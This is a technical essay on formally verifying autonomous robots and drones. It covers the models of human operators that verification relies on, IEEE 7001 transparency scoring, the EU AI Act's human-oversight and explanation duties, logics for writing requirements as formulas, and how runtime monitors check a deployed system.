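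A hazard analysis can include errors that no written procedure would suggest, but only if the analysts think of them. Bolton and colleagues' software generates errors automatically, but only as departures from the procedure in the task model.

These requirements represent the person mainly through events to which the robot must respond, which can hide a risk. The robot must pause as soon as it detects a potential collision with the user, and it must detect potential collisions with a probability of at least 0.9. If it misses one, it has not broken the rule about pausing, because that rule applies only after detection. If detections are independent, a robot with a detection rate of exactly 0.9 would detect all ten potential collisions in a session only 35% of the time. FRET's check for conflicts ignores the probabilities, so it could not reveal this problem. To calculate the risk of injury,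 engineers would also need a model of how often users move into the robot's path and whether they keep still after a reminder. Chakraborty and colleagues leave verification of the team's behaviour to future work.

### When people depart from the model

Real operators can differ from all of these models. They may work in a way that no task model contains, or understand the machine in a way that no training taught. People also change over time. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* distinguishes tiredness that builds up within a day from abilities that improve or decline over months, and adds that people and robots adapt to each other. Measurements taken before deployment may therefore become inaccurate as the robot changes how its users behave. Critics can reasonably question how far a proof about a modeled operator applies to real ones.

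The article's reply is that a formal model forces engineers to state their assumptions about people. Leaving the operator out of the model does not remove those assumptions, since a requirement that the pilot can override the autopilot is of little use if the pilot never notices the need to. A result about the combined system has the form

A → G

where A describes how the operator behaves and G is the guarantee. If the model of the machine is accurate, G can fail only when A fails, so

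P(G fails) ≤ P(A fails)

Engineers can estimate the right-hand side by experiment. Suppose A is the condition that the pilot answers every warning within five seconds, and pilots meet it in all of 300 independent simulated flights. The engineers can then be 95% confident that A fails in at most about 1% of flights like these. That may be enough for a convenience feature, but it is far too weak for a system that must not fail more than once in a million flights.

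A runtime monitor can also check A during operation and trigger a fallback if A fails. This works here because the pilot's answer has a deadline. Some driver-assistance systems already track where drivers look and suggest a break when they detect signs of sleepiness. For the dressing robot, Rafiq and colleagues (2025) combined task monitoring with decisions that adapt the robot's behaviour during the task.

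Beliefs are harder to monitor than actions. The drone can record a hard push on the stick, but not whether the operator still expects it to brake. Researchers can test for this expectation in a simulator by pausing the flight after a hard push and asking operators what the drone will do if someone steps in front of it. If many say it will brake, the error state is a practical danger and the designers should change the interface. If nearly all answer correctly, the simplified model in the check was wrong about those operators, and the engineers should correct it before relying on its other results.

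## What laws and standards accept as evidence

Laws and technical standards on autonomous systems mostly require documents, test results and audits, and they require more of these where a failure could do more harm. Manufacturers can include a formal proof in their documentation but seldom have to. A simulator test of what operators believe is therefore closer than a formal proof to what regulators accept.

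### Scoring transparency under IEEE 7001

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published IEEE 7001-2021, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, in March 2022. The standard is free to read and applies to both physical machines, such as care robots, and software, such as medical diagnosis systems (AI Standards Hub, *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*, 2022). *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft on which it is based.

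The draft names five groups of recipients, each with its own scale from 0 to 5: users, the general public (including bystanders), safety certification agencies, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Every level is a yes-or-no requirement, and the assessor checks whether the feature is demonstrably present. Level 1 covers what a well-designed product already has. The drafters deliberately set some higher levels beyond what robots could do in 2021.

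Suppose the firefighting drone comes with a manual and a training simulator, and tells its operator the cause of every abort within three seconds. It also records video and keeps a time-stamped log, in the manufacturer's own file format, of sensor readings, commands, motor outputs, decisions and the reasons for them. For the operator, who counts as a user, it scores as follows:

| Level | Requirement for users | Drone |
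|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | Yes |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | Yes |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | No |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" | No |
| 5 | Not defined | |

The drone does not meet level 3, which requires that users be able to ask about whatever the robot did last. It explains only aborts, so an operator who asks why it circled the building gets no answer.

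For an accident investigator, the result is odder:

| Level | Requirement for accident investigators | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident | Yes |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs | Yes |
| 3 | A log in an open or industry-standard format that includes high-level decisions | Decisions only |
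| 4 | The reasons for those decisions | Yes |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators visualise the log | No |

These levels are cumulative, so the drone scores only 2, even though its log contains the reasons that level 4 requires. Changing to a standard file format would raise the score to 4. Most manufacturers could not do this in 2021 because, as Winfield and colleagues note, no logging standard existed for robots in general. A log without reasons would also score 2, although an investigator would learn much less from it.

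A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one group. Winfield and colleagues therefore think it is misleading to report only that a system complies, and want assessors to give the score for each group. The draft leaves designers to decide which levels a product needs, based on an assessment of the ethical risks. Ideally, they also record why they left out the higher levels. In one worked example, a company planning a vacuum-cleaning robot for hospitals chooses level 3 for accident investigators but no "why" function for users, because lights and sounds can indicate the robot's few behaviours.

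The scores measure which features a system has, not whether anyone understands them. The draft defines transparency as honest information about causes, in a form meaningful to the recipient, which should rule out a message like "Mission aborted for operational reasons". But the levels for users include no comprehension test, so a drone could reach level 3 with explanations that few operators can follow.

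Formal proofs fit best into the scale for certification agencies. At the lowest level of that scale, the manufacturer documents how it verified and validated the system. Higher levels may require a simulation of the system, or the source code and everything else an agency needs to repeat the verification. A model-checking result that the agency can rerun would be strong evidence at those higher levels.

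### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is legally binding, but its requirements are less specific than the IEEE levels. Three of its articles relate to explainability and human oversight, and they apply to "high-risk" systems. These are either systems used for listed purposes, such as recruitment and credit scoring (Annex III), or products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices (Annex I).

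The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a fire brigade. The provider must also supply instructions for use, which include the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, the human oversight measures and, where relevant, how to read the logs. The instructions need to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". The article therefore doesn't expressly require an explanation of each action, and a provider could argue that a good manual is enough.

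The European Commission's text of *Article 14* deals with the people who oversee the system. The provider must enable them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all
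- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

The provider can build these measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to take.

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer that used the output of most Annex III systems to make a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A rejected job applicant could use this right, but the article doesn't say that the employer must state what would have led to an offer, which is the kind of counterfactual explanation Finkbeiner and Siber require. The right belongs to the people affected by such decisions, so a drone's operator doesn't get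 it when a mission is aborted.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

Most of these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems.

| Duty | Original date | Current date | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14, Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | No |
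| Articles 13 and 14, Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | No |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | Yes, but see below |

Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed requirements, so it applies from the general starting date of 2 August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The wording leaves unclear whether anyone can use the right before then. An employer could argue that nobody can. A rejected applicant could reply that Annex III already lists recruitment systems and that lawmakers chose not to postpone Article 86.

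If a model was on the market before the relevant new date, its provider can keep selling it without meeting the requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to robots and aircraft indirectly. The 2026 regulation removed machinery from the products directly subject to them. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For civil aviation, the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it adopts rules on AI safety components. A manufacturer of civil drones would therefore look to aviation law for the exact wording of its duties.

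### Standards that are not ready

Harmonised standards are European standards written at the Commission's request. They are supposed to turn the Act's general wording into testable requirements, and a manufacturer that follows one can presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

The standards are late, which the European Parliament and Council give as one reason for postponing the high-risk requirements. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the new dates give the standards committee time to publish. The Commission had proposed linking the start of the requirements to the availability of standards. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, and Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* points out that these apply even if the standards are still missing.

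Official guidance is also incomplete. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission published draft guidelines in May 2026 on which systems count as high-risk and has until August 2027 to issue the final version.

Two international documents from 2025 give manufacturers and customers a shared vocabulary for transparency and explainability, but they don't specify a score that a system has to reach. ISO/IEC 12792 sets out a taxonomy of the information that makes an AI system transparent, and ISO/IEC TS 6254 describes approaches to explainability.

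### Automated cars and traffic law

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. The Act defines "legally" as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The safety benchmark is a careful and competent human driver. The Act became law in May 2024, but most of the authorisation scheme depends on further regulations, which will also settle much of the detail about evidence. In 2025, the government planned to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027.

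This test is probabilistic. The formula □¬infraction requires that the car never break a traffic rule, whereas the Act requires something closer to

P(infraction in a mile of driving) ≤ ε

where ε is whatever risk the government accepts. Road tests can support such a claim, but they take a lot of driving. If ε is one in a million and infractions are independent, a manufacturer needs about three million miles without any infraction to be 95% confident of meeting it. A software update can make those miles much less informative, as Waymo's August 2025 release did when it changed how the cars behaved around school buses.

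United Nations Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways and similar roads. While active, the system must obey local traffic rules. Approval combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety documentation with tests on a track and on public roads. The car must also record events such as the driver taking over. A broader UN regulation on automated driving, drafted for adoption in June 2026, also requires manufacturers to provide a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough) and to monitor their cars after sale.

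Neither the British Act nor Regulation No. 157 turns traffic rules into formulas. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) cites Rule 163 of the UK Highway Code, which tells drivers to move back to the left as soon as possible after overtaking but not to "cut in". An engineer has to decide how small a gap counts as cutting in. Another rule tells drivers not to pull out in a way that makes someone else slow down. Whether a car complies depends on how the other driver reacts, so a proof would need assumptions about that driver.

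### Turning a duty into a formula

The duty to provide a stop button is the easiest part of Article 14 to formalise. With a stop button or something similar, the overseer must be able to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". A first attempt for the drone is

□(stop → ◇ halted)

This is inadequate in two ways: it sets no deadline, and a drone that cuts its motors at 40 metres would satisfy it. A better version is

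□(stop → ◇[0,30] (landed_clear ∧ (motors_off W restart)))

Here landed_clear means the drone is on the ground with its motors off and nobody within three metres. The symbol W means the motors stay off until the operator gives a restart command, or forever if none comes. At a descent rate of two metres per second, landing from 40 metres takes 20 seconds, which leaves ten seconds to find a clear spot.

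Engineers can check the resulting safety property with a model checker or a runtime monitor. Suppose "stop" means that the operator has pressed the button. The model checker could then return a failing run in which smoke blocks the radio signal as the operator presses the button, and the drone keeps spraying. The same run would pass if "stop" meant that the drone had received the command. The first meaning fits the law better, because Article 14 is about what the person can do. To satisfy the property under that meaning, the console could repeat the command until the drone acknowledges it, and the drone could land by itself after five seconds without contact.

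Writing the formula also exposes questions that the article leaves open. One is whether the operator may cancel a landing after ten seconds. Under the formula as written, the drone must still land. Another is what should happen if there are people everywhere below. No design can meet the formula in that case, so the engineers need to add an assumption that a clear spot is within reach or define a second-best safe state.

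The formula leaves out the legal wording it has no symbols for. The law requires the provider to enable a person to stop the system, which includes giving them what they need to judge when to do so, but the formula covers only what happens after they press the button. It also replaces "appropriate and proportionate" with the engineers' figures of 30 seconds and three metres. A regulator could accept 30 seconds over an empty yard but reject it beside a crowded street.

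Other phrases lose more:

| Wording in the Act | Possible stand-in for the drone | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "halt in a safe state" | On the ground within 30 seconds, nobody within three metres | Whether that is fast enough in a particular emergency |
| "sufficiently transparent" | The screen always shows enough to determine the cause of an abort | All other output, and whether people can use the information |
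| "properly understand" | At least 80% of new teleoperators pass a simulator test | Situations the test does not include |

A drone that passes all three checks has met three reasonable interpretations of the Act, but an authority or a court can still decide that the Act requires more.

### How precise the law should be

Researchers who want to verify these duties find the texts too abstract. Leue and colleagues cite an analysis by Walke and others, which concluded that the AI Act's abstract rules make it hard to define specific metrics for explainability. They call for standards that engineers can build to and auditors can check compliance with. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a working group with members from Airbus, Renault, Thales and other companies also listed specifiability, explainability and verifiability among seven main challenges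 in certifying machine learning.

General wording lets one law cover recruitment software, medical devices and much else, including technology that doesn't exist yet. A 30-second limit makes sense for a drone but not for a surgical robot, and a limit in the Act itself would be slow to change. Winfield and colleagues had the same difficulty when drafting definitions that had to apply to every autonomous system and still allow a yes-or-no answer. They hoped more detailed standards would follow for particular fields, such as vehicles and healthcare.

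The Act can be precise where it deals with one technology. For remote biometric identification, which can recognise people from a distance, Article 14 forbids the deployer to act on a match unless at least two people have separately confirmed it. Apart from an exception for some police and border uses, and the condition that the two people be competent, this is almost a formula already:

□(act_on_match → confirmations ≥ 2)

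A precise rule can still be ineffective, because two people who both trust the system too much may confirm the same wrong match. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that a law for all fields must be vague, but objects that Article 14 does not deal with known weaknesses of human oversight. For example, people trust a system more when it is more accurate, and are then less likely to notice when it fails. The Act's final text mentions over-reliance, but requires only that overseers be enabled to "remain aware" of it. Translating this requirement into logic would not fix the problem, because evidence about which measures keep people alert would still be missing.

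The Act's abstract wording is therefore defensible, but the missing standards are a serious problem. The stopping time, the distance from people and the pass mark for operators belong in standards for each type of machine, where experts can revise them as evidence accumulates. Until these standards exist, each manufacturer has to choose its own figures, and two manufacturers could claim to meet the same duty when one's drone lands in ten seconds and the other's in two minutes.

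## Whether all the requirements can be checked together

A manufacturer that has settled on figures for stopping time and distance can write each of the drone's duties as a formula, and then has to decide how to check the formulas. Finkbeiner and Siber offer a single language for requirements about time, knowledge and counterfactuals, with one general algorithm for checking them. Many robotics researchers use a different method for each part of a system and combine the results. The choice matters because separate methods can produce two correct results that don't apply to the same drone.

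### Four formulas, one specification

The drone's four requirements can be written as follows:

| Requirement | Formula | Logic it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Never spray a person | □¬(spraying ∧ person_in_jet) | Temporal logic |
| Report every fire | □(fire_detected → ◇ report_sent) | Temporal logic |
| Warn bystanders within two seconds | □((camera_start ∧ person_nearby) → ◇[0,2] alarm) | Temporal logic with time limits |
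| The operator knows why a mission ended | □(aborted → ∃X. K_op(X causes aborted)) | YLTL² |

In the last formula, "op" is the operator, and the cause X ranges over what the battery and the bystander do. If each step of the model lasts one second, ordinary temporal logic can also express the warning rule, because ◇[0,2] alarm then means that the alarm sounds now, at the next step or at the one after that. YLTL² contains all of ordinary temporal logic, so an engineer can join the four formulas with "and" into a single specification.

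The benefit of checking the four requirements together comes from using the same model for all of them, not from joining them into one formula. A system satisfies a formula if all its traces do, so a model passes the joint check exactly when it passes the four separate checks.

That model has to contain everything the requirements mention. Suppose it records where a person stands on a grid of 400 squares, three values of the warning timer, whether a report is pending, four battery levels and six activities. If every combination can occur, it has 57,600 states. An ordinary model checker can handle the first three formulas at that size. For the fourth, the running time of Finkbeiner and colleagues' method grows polynomially with the size of the system and exponentially with the size of the formula for the outcome. The outcome here is a single fact, so the main problem is the number of states.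 Their prototype has handled systems with up to several thousand states.

An engineer could replace the grid with one fact, whether a person is in the jet, which leaves 288 states. If the checking time grew with the square of the number of states, a check that took one second on the small model would take about 11 hours on the large one. But the small model also allows runs that the real drone cannot produce, such as a person appearing in the jet from nowhere. A result about the small model applies to the drone only if the requirement stays true when those runs are removed.

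### Whether any drone could comply

Before designing a system, engineers may want to know whether any system could meet all the requirements. Checking the requirements together can reveal conflicts that separate checks would miss, since each requirement may be achievable alone even when the combination is not.

*Deciding Hyperproperties Combined with Functional Specifications* (Beutner, Carral and colleagues, 2022) treats a specification as a pair (ψ, φ), where ψ covers ordinary requirements on single runs and φ is a hyperproperty. The pair is consistent if some non-empty set of runs satisfies φ as a whole and every run in the set satisfies ψ.

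In their example, each run describes one agent that passes on data. The hyperproperty requires that every agent send at some step, and that some agent receive at that same step. A single agent that sends and receives at the same step would satisfy the hyperproperty. But the ordinary requirement is that each agent receive exactly once and send at the next step, so an agent that sends at step 5 needs another that receives at step 5 and sends at step 6, which needs another, and so on. Only an infinite set of runs satisfies both requirements, so a program that tries ever larger finite sets will never find a set that works.

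The rule about the operator's knowledge causes no such trouble in its simplest form, where any two runs that look the same must have the same recorded cause, because a drone with only one possible run satisfies it. Privacy rules are harder because they have the form "for every run there is another". For instance, for every run with a bystander, there might need to be one without a bystander that looks the same to the public. Beutner and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide every case of this form if engineers can add any ordinary temporal requirements, even if the hyperproperty contains only one "always". Their partial algorithm often succeeds and can sometimes prove that no system can meet the requirements.

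Engineers can therefore always get an answer about a finished finite model, given enough time and memory, but they cannot always get one about a list of requirements. This is a reason to write a rough design early and check that.

### What refinement can break

Refinement preserves safety and liveness but can expose a secret, as it did when the drone got a better battery. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) discusses this problem under the name "refinement paradox".

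Explainability can also fail, as a hypothetical drone with four possible runs shows. Its battery is either low or fine at the start of a mission, and the drone then either aborts or continues. The operator's screen shows only whether it aborted, and an onlooker outside the building sees the same. The requirements are that the drone never continues with a low battery, the operator knows the cause of every abort, and the onlooker never knows that the battery is low.

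| Design | Possible runs | Never continues when low | Operator knows the cause | Onlooker never knows it is low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Low: aborts or continues. Fine: aborts or continues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stricter | Low: aborts. Fine: aborts or continues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Strictest | Low: aborts. Fine: continues | Yes | Yes | No |

The second column follows from the definition of a cause that Finkbeiner and colleagues use. In the open design, the drone could have continued at the same battery level, so avoiding the abort required no change to the battery. The cause is therefore the empty set, which means the abort was effectively due to chance. The cause is the same in both runs that end in an abort, so the operator knows it.

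The stricter design removes the run in which the drone continues with a low battery. If the battery is low, it now causes the abort, since only a better battery would have prevented it. If the battery is fine, the abort is still due to chance. The operator sees "Mission aborted" either way and cannot tell which explanation applies. The strictest design solves this problem by also removing the run in which the drone aborts with a fine battery, but then the onlooker can infer from any abort that the battery is low.

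Suppose one team checks the operator's knowledge on the open design, and another checks the battery rule on the stricter one. Both correctly report a pass, but the drone that the company builds fails the first requirement. A joint check of the stricter design would reveal this. It would also confirm that all three requirements hold if the battery level is shown on the operator's screen, where the onlooker can't see it. However, when the drone aborts with a good battery, the operator still learns only that the model leaves the choice open. To supply a reason, the engineers would have to add whatever drives that choice to the model, such as the presence of a bystander.

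*Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (2018) gives the general condition for requirements to survive refinement. A requirement survives if it is subset-closed, meaning that whenever a set of runs satisfies it, every subset of those runs does too. All trace properties are subset-closed, as is the simple rule that the operator can identify a recorded cause, but the causal rule in the table is not. According to *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation* (2019), a compiler preserves every hyperproperty only if the compiled program has exactly the same behaviours as the original.

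A less drastic remedy is to restrict which refinements count as valid. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) do this in *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* for operating systems that run several programs at once. In their example, a policy lets one program send messages to another but forbids any information from flowing back. A faulty send function reveals to the sender when the receiver's queue is full, which leaks information in the forbidden direction. This function can still pass the usual refinement test, because the test may compare only the messages in the queues.

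Sun and colleagues also require each step that changes what some program can observe to match a step in the specification that does the same, and the policy must either permit both or forbid both. They used this method to prove the security of a revised message system and a sealed-bid auction, and found that it took little more work than ordinary refinement proofs. The method protects secrets but does not guarantee that an operator still knows the cause of an abort, so the drone's engineers would have to check this again after every refinement.

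### Three seconds to read, four to take over

Requirements can also compete for the operator's time. Suppose the drone is flying through smoke at six metres per second when a sensor fails. It hands control to the operator 30 metres from a wall, which leaves five seconds. Suppose also that the operator takes three seconds to read the explanation and four to take over, and cannot do both at once. The operator then needs

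3 + 4 = 7 seconds > 5 seconds

and the drone hits the wall two seconds before the operator has control.

Separate checks can miss a conflict between the explanation and takeover requirements. The explanation passes a test that it can be read within five seconds. The takeover also passes a five-second test if that test assumes the operator starts at once. The conflict appears only in a model where the same person reads the explanation and takes over.

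| Way out | What has to change | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Explain earlier | Send the message at least 42 metres from the wall | Certainty: the drone must predict the failure, so it will raise more false alarms |
| Fly more slowly | Stay below about 4.3 metres per second | Time to reach the fire |
| Shorten the message | Make it readable in one second | Detail: "Wall ahead, climb" does not explain which sensor failed |
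| Explain afterwards | Let the operator take over first | Understanding at the moment of action, so the operator may choose the wrong manoeuvre |
| Stop automatically | Hover while the operator reads | Immediate control by the operator; it also requires brakes that work without the failed sensor |

Hovering is the best choice for a drone that can do it safely, because it removes the deadline. A car on a motorway has no equivalent, so it makes more sense for the car to give a short instruction first and a fuller explanation afterwards. The requirement must then be rewritten, because the operator no longer knows the cause at the moment of the handover. It could allow, say, 20 seconds for the operator to learn the cause.

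The calculation treats three and four seconds as fixed, but these times vary between people. If takeover times follow a normal distribution with a mean of four seconds and a standard deviation of one, about 16% of takeovers last longer than five seconds even without a message to read. Engineers should therefore use the time that a slow operator needs, not the average.

### Different methods for different parts

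The main argument for using several methods is that no single method suits every part of a robot. Model checking can cover every run of a controller, which tests cannot, but it cannot establish that a camera recognises people in smoke. Tests can estimate how often the camera succeeds.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) examines this problem. It reports on a workshop that Marie Farrell, Matt Luckcuck and two colleagues organised in June 2024. One group of participants scored the workshop's case studies on ten criteria that affect the choice of verification method, including how quickly a person would have to take over. They suggest scoring the methods in the same way and using the scores to match methods to case studies.

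The report describes two ways to combine methods. Engineers can apply several to the same part, or a different one to each part. In the second case, contracts like those for the cockpit assistant connect the parts, and the guarantees of one part must cover the assumptions of the next. For the drone's spraying rule, the contracts might be:

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
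| Camera | Enough light and no thick smoke | Detects anyone in the watched area within 0.5 seconds | Tests on recorded images |
| Controller | The camera is right | Orders the valve to close within 0.1 seconds | Model checking |
| Valve | Normal water pressure | Stops the jet within 0.2 seconds | Bench tests |

Together, the parts take up to 0.8 seconds to stop the jet. Someone walking at two metres per second covers 1.6 metres in that time, so the watched area must extend at least that far beyond the jet. Deriving this figure from the contracts doesn't require a model of the whole drone. The contracts also reveal a weakness in the argument, since a firefighting drone will often meet thick smoke.

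Contracts of this kind work less well for knowledge and privacy, which depend on everything a person can observe. Suppose a public flight log lists every abort, and a window in the charging station shows which drones are charging. Neither alone reveals whether an abort was due to the battery or a bystander, because the log omits the cause and the window doesn't show which drones aborted. But someone who sees both, and knows that a drone with a critical battery always charges on its return, can conclude that an abort without charging was due to a bystander.

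### A robot that hands over table legs

*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) applies several methods to the same task, in which a humanoid robot helps a person assemble a table. The robot picks up a table leg, holds it out, and lets go if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. The researchers set a target of 95% successful handovers for a factory and 60% for a research prototype.

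The researchers began with a probabilistic model in PRISM, which gave a success rate of almost 100%. In a physics simulation running the robot's real control code, only 80 of 100 attempts succeeded. The robot sometimes dropped the leg, a failure they hadn't included in the PRISM model. The simulation exaggerated this problem, since the real robot dropped the leg in only 3 of 100 trials without a person. Finally, ten volunteers made ten attempts each, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. Two of the failures were dropped legs, seven were missed pulls and three were errors in locating the hand.

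The researchers then corrected both models. The adjusted simulation succeeded in 439 of 500 runs (87.8%). It also revealed an unexpected crash, which happened when the software that plans the arm's movements failed to respond in time.

Putting the measured sensor errors into the PRISM model barely changed its result, because the modelled robot kept taking new readings until one was right. In the experiments, the error rates applied to whole handovers. Once the researchers allowed each sensor only one reading per handover, the success rate fell to

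0.929 × 0.969 ≈ 90.0%

where the factors are the reliability of the pressure and location sensors. Adding the 2% rate of dropped legs reduced it to 88.2%, and adding the crash, at 0.2%, reduced it to 88.0%.

The close agreement is weaker evidence for combining methods than it looks, because the researchers fitted both models to the experiment. The better evidence is that simulation revealed two kinds of failure missing from the formal model, and the experiment corrected the simulation's estimate of one of them. If the 100 attempts can be treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 80% to 94%, so it is reasonably clear that the robot met the 60% target but not the 95% one.

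The researchers did not reconcile the methods on their other requirements, and some of the results differ:

| Requirement | PRISM model | Simulation | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the person is ready, hand over the leg | 88% | 446 of 446 | 88 of 98 |
| If the person is not ready, do not hand it over | 100% | 53 of 53 | Never arose |
| Start at restricted speed | Not modelled | 437 of 500 | 78 of 98 |
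| Move the hand slowly within 10 cm of the person | Not modelled | Never arose | 90 of 90 |

The first row shows that combining results can be misleading, because the simulation and the experiment tested different requirements with the same English wording. In the simulation, "ready" meant that the sensors reported the person as ready, so a sensor error could not count as a failure. In the experiment, it meant that the person really was ready. The table also shows that only the experiment provided evidence for the last requirement, while the evidence for the second came entirely from the other two methods.

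### Joining the results in an assurance case

An assurance case extends a safety case to other claims, such as those about privacy or explainability. For the drone, the top claim might be that it is acceptable for use at warehouses. Four claims would support this, one per requirement. The evidence would be the contracts for the spraying claim, model checking for the reporting and warning claims, and a knowledge check plus a simulator test with operators for the explanation claim.

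The argument should also claim that all this evidence concerns the same version of the drone and uses the same definitions. That claim fails for the drone with four runs, where the version differs, and for the handover study, which uses "ready" in a different sense.

If the engineers have 95% confidence in each of the four supporting claims, they can be sure of only 80% confidence in all four together, because the 5% risks of error may add up. To reach 95% overall by this method, they need 98.75% confidence in each claim. This calculation is possible only where the evidence is statistical. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* leaves open how to compare confidence from a proof with confidence from tests, and how to make sure that different methods verify the same property.

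### What researchers have checked in one model

The workshop report calls for requirements beyond function and safety, including social, legal and ethical ones. It says that these are hard to express in existing modelling languages, and that new languages must remain simple enough to analyse automatically. Abeywickrama and colleagues called for something similar in 2022 but deliberately left the formalisation for later.

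Modelling and Analysis in Mobility Software Engineering (MASE), a research programme on automated driving, has the broadest aim of the report's 11 case studies. It aims to verify safety, liveness, fairness, morality and explainability by combining abstract models of traffic, software agents that resolve moral conflicts, and self-explaining digital twins. The report gives no result from checking the five properties together, and it lists the step from abstract analysis to real vehicles as an open problem.

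The combinations that researchers have checked are narrower:

| Combination | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Safety and liveness | Routine in ordinary model checking |
| Explainability and privacy | Finkbeiner and colleagues: an auction, which meets both only with three or more bidders, and simple games |
| Social, legal and ethical rules with deadlines | Getir Yaman and colleagues: two rules for a drone and five for a dressing robot |
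| Safety and an operator's slips | Bolton and colleagues: a radiation therapy machine |
| Safety, liveness, a timed social rule and knowledge of causes | None of these studies |

The last row is the drone's full specification. YLTL² can express all four requirements, so the logic is not the obstacle. The simplified drone model has 288 states, which is within the range that the prototype has handled. Checking all four requirements together on that model would be a useful first experiment, but it would not show how well the method works on a detailed model of a drone and its surroundings.

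For larger systems, the practical approach is to divide the work by how the requirements interact. The spraying and reporting rules can go to separate tools with contracts between them. Explanations, privacy and the operator's reaction time belong in one model, because a change made for one can break another. Languages for component contracts, reusable patterns for assurance cases and tools that work together would make this division easier, but the workshop's roadmap places them 10 to 20 years away.

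## Whether a result about a model holds for the deployed system

The real drone can break its four requirements even if a model of it meets them all. Its camera can miss people, its motors can respond late, and it may contain software trained on examples, whose behaviour nobody can write down exactly. How useful a proof is depends on how often the real drone behaves differently from the model and whether anyone notices.

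### A detector that misses people

The drone's warning rule has two versions, which are easy to confuse:

□((camera_start ∧ person_detected) → ◇[0,2] alarm)

□((camera_start ∧ person_nearby) → ◇[0,2] alarm)

A design check like Getir Yaman and colleagues' takes every measured value as true, so it establishes only the first formula. Bystanders care about the second. If the drone warns only the people it detects, every miss breaks the second formula. Suppose a fleet starts filming near a bystander 2,000 times a year and the detector misses 1% of these people. Then

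expected violations = 2,000 × 0.01 = 20 a year

even though the proof is correct. To expect no more than one violation a year, the fleet would need a miss rate of 0.05% or lower. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 6,000 independent test encounters without a miss.

The miss rate also depends on conditions. If 200 of the 2,000 encounters happen in thick smoke, where the detector misses 30% of people, the expected number of violations rises from 20 to 78. *Assured Autonomy* (2020), the report of a US workshop series, concludes that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, and that engineers should state how sensitive it is to changes in that context.

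Some rules depend implicitly on sensing. In Calinescu and colleagues' rules for a care robot, the duty to call for help after a fall begins when the robot registers the event HumanOnFloor. A robot that never detects the fall therefore complies with the written rule even if it doesn't call for help.

Engineers can sometimes remove the dependence on the detector. If the drone sounded its alarm whenever it started filming, the warning rule would hold no matter how poor the detector was. But if the fleet starts filming 10,000 times a year, 8,000 of those alarms would sound with nobody nearby.

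Researchers can also try to verify the learned component itself. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes an underwater vehicle for inspecting pipes and cables, for which researchers verified neural networks that interpret sonar data. Proofs about such networks typically show that small changes to an input don't change the output. Such proofs can't show that the network recognises every person, because nobody has a formula for what a person looks like.

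### What a monitor can decide

A runtime monitor checks the deployed system against the same formula that engineers checked on the model. It examines one run instead of all possible runs, so it takes much less computation than model checking and needs no model of the system.

Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal*, use monitors with four verdicts. Two are final: the run has satisfied the requirement, or it has violated it. The other two are provisional and depend on what would follow if the run stopped now. For the drone's warning rule, a monitor of this kind might report:

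| Second | What the monitor observes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The camera is off | Satisfied so far |
| 10 | The camera starts with a person nearby | Not satisfied so far |
| 11 | The alarm sounds | Satisfied so far |
| 40 | The camera starts again with a person nearby | Not satisfied so far |
| 42 | There is still no alarm | Violated |

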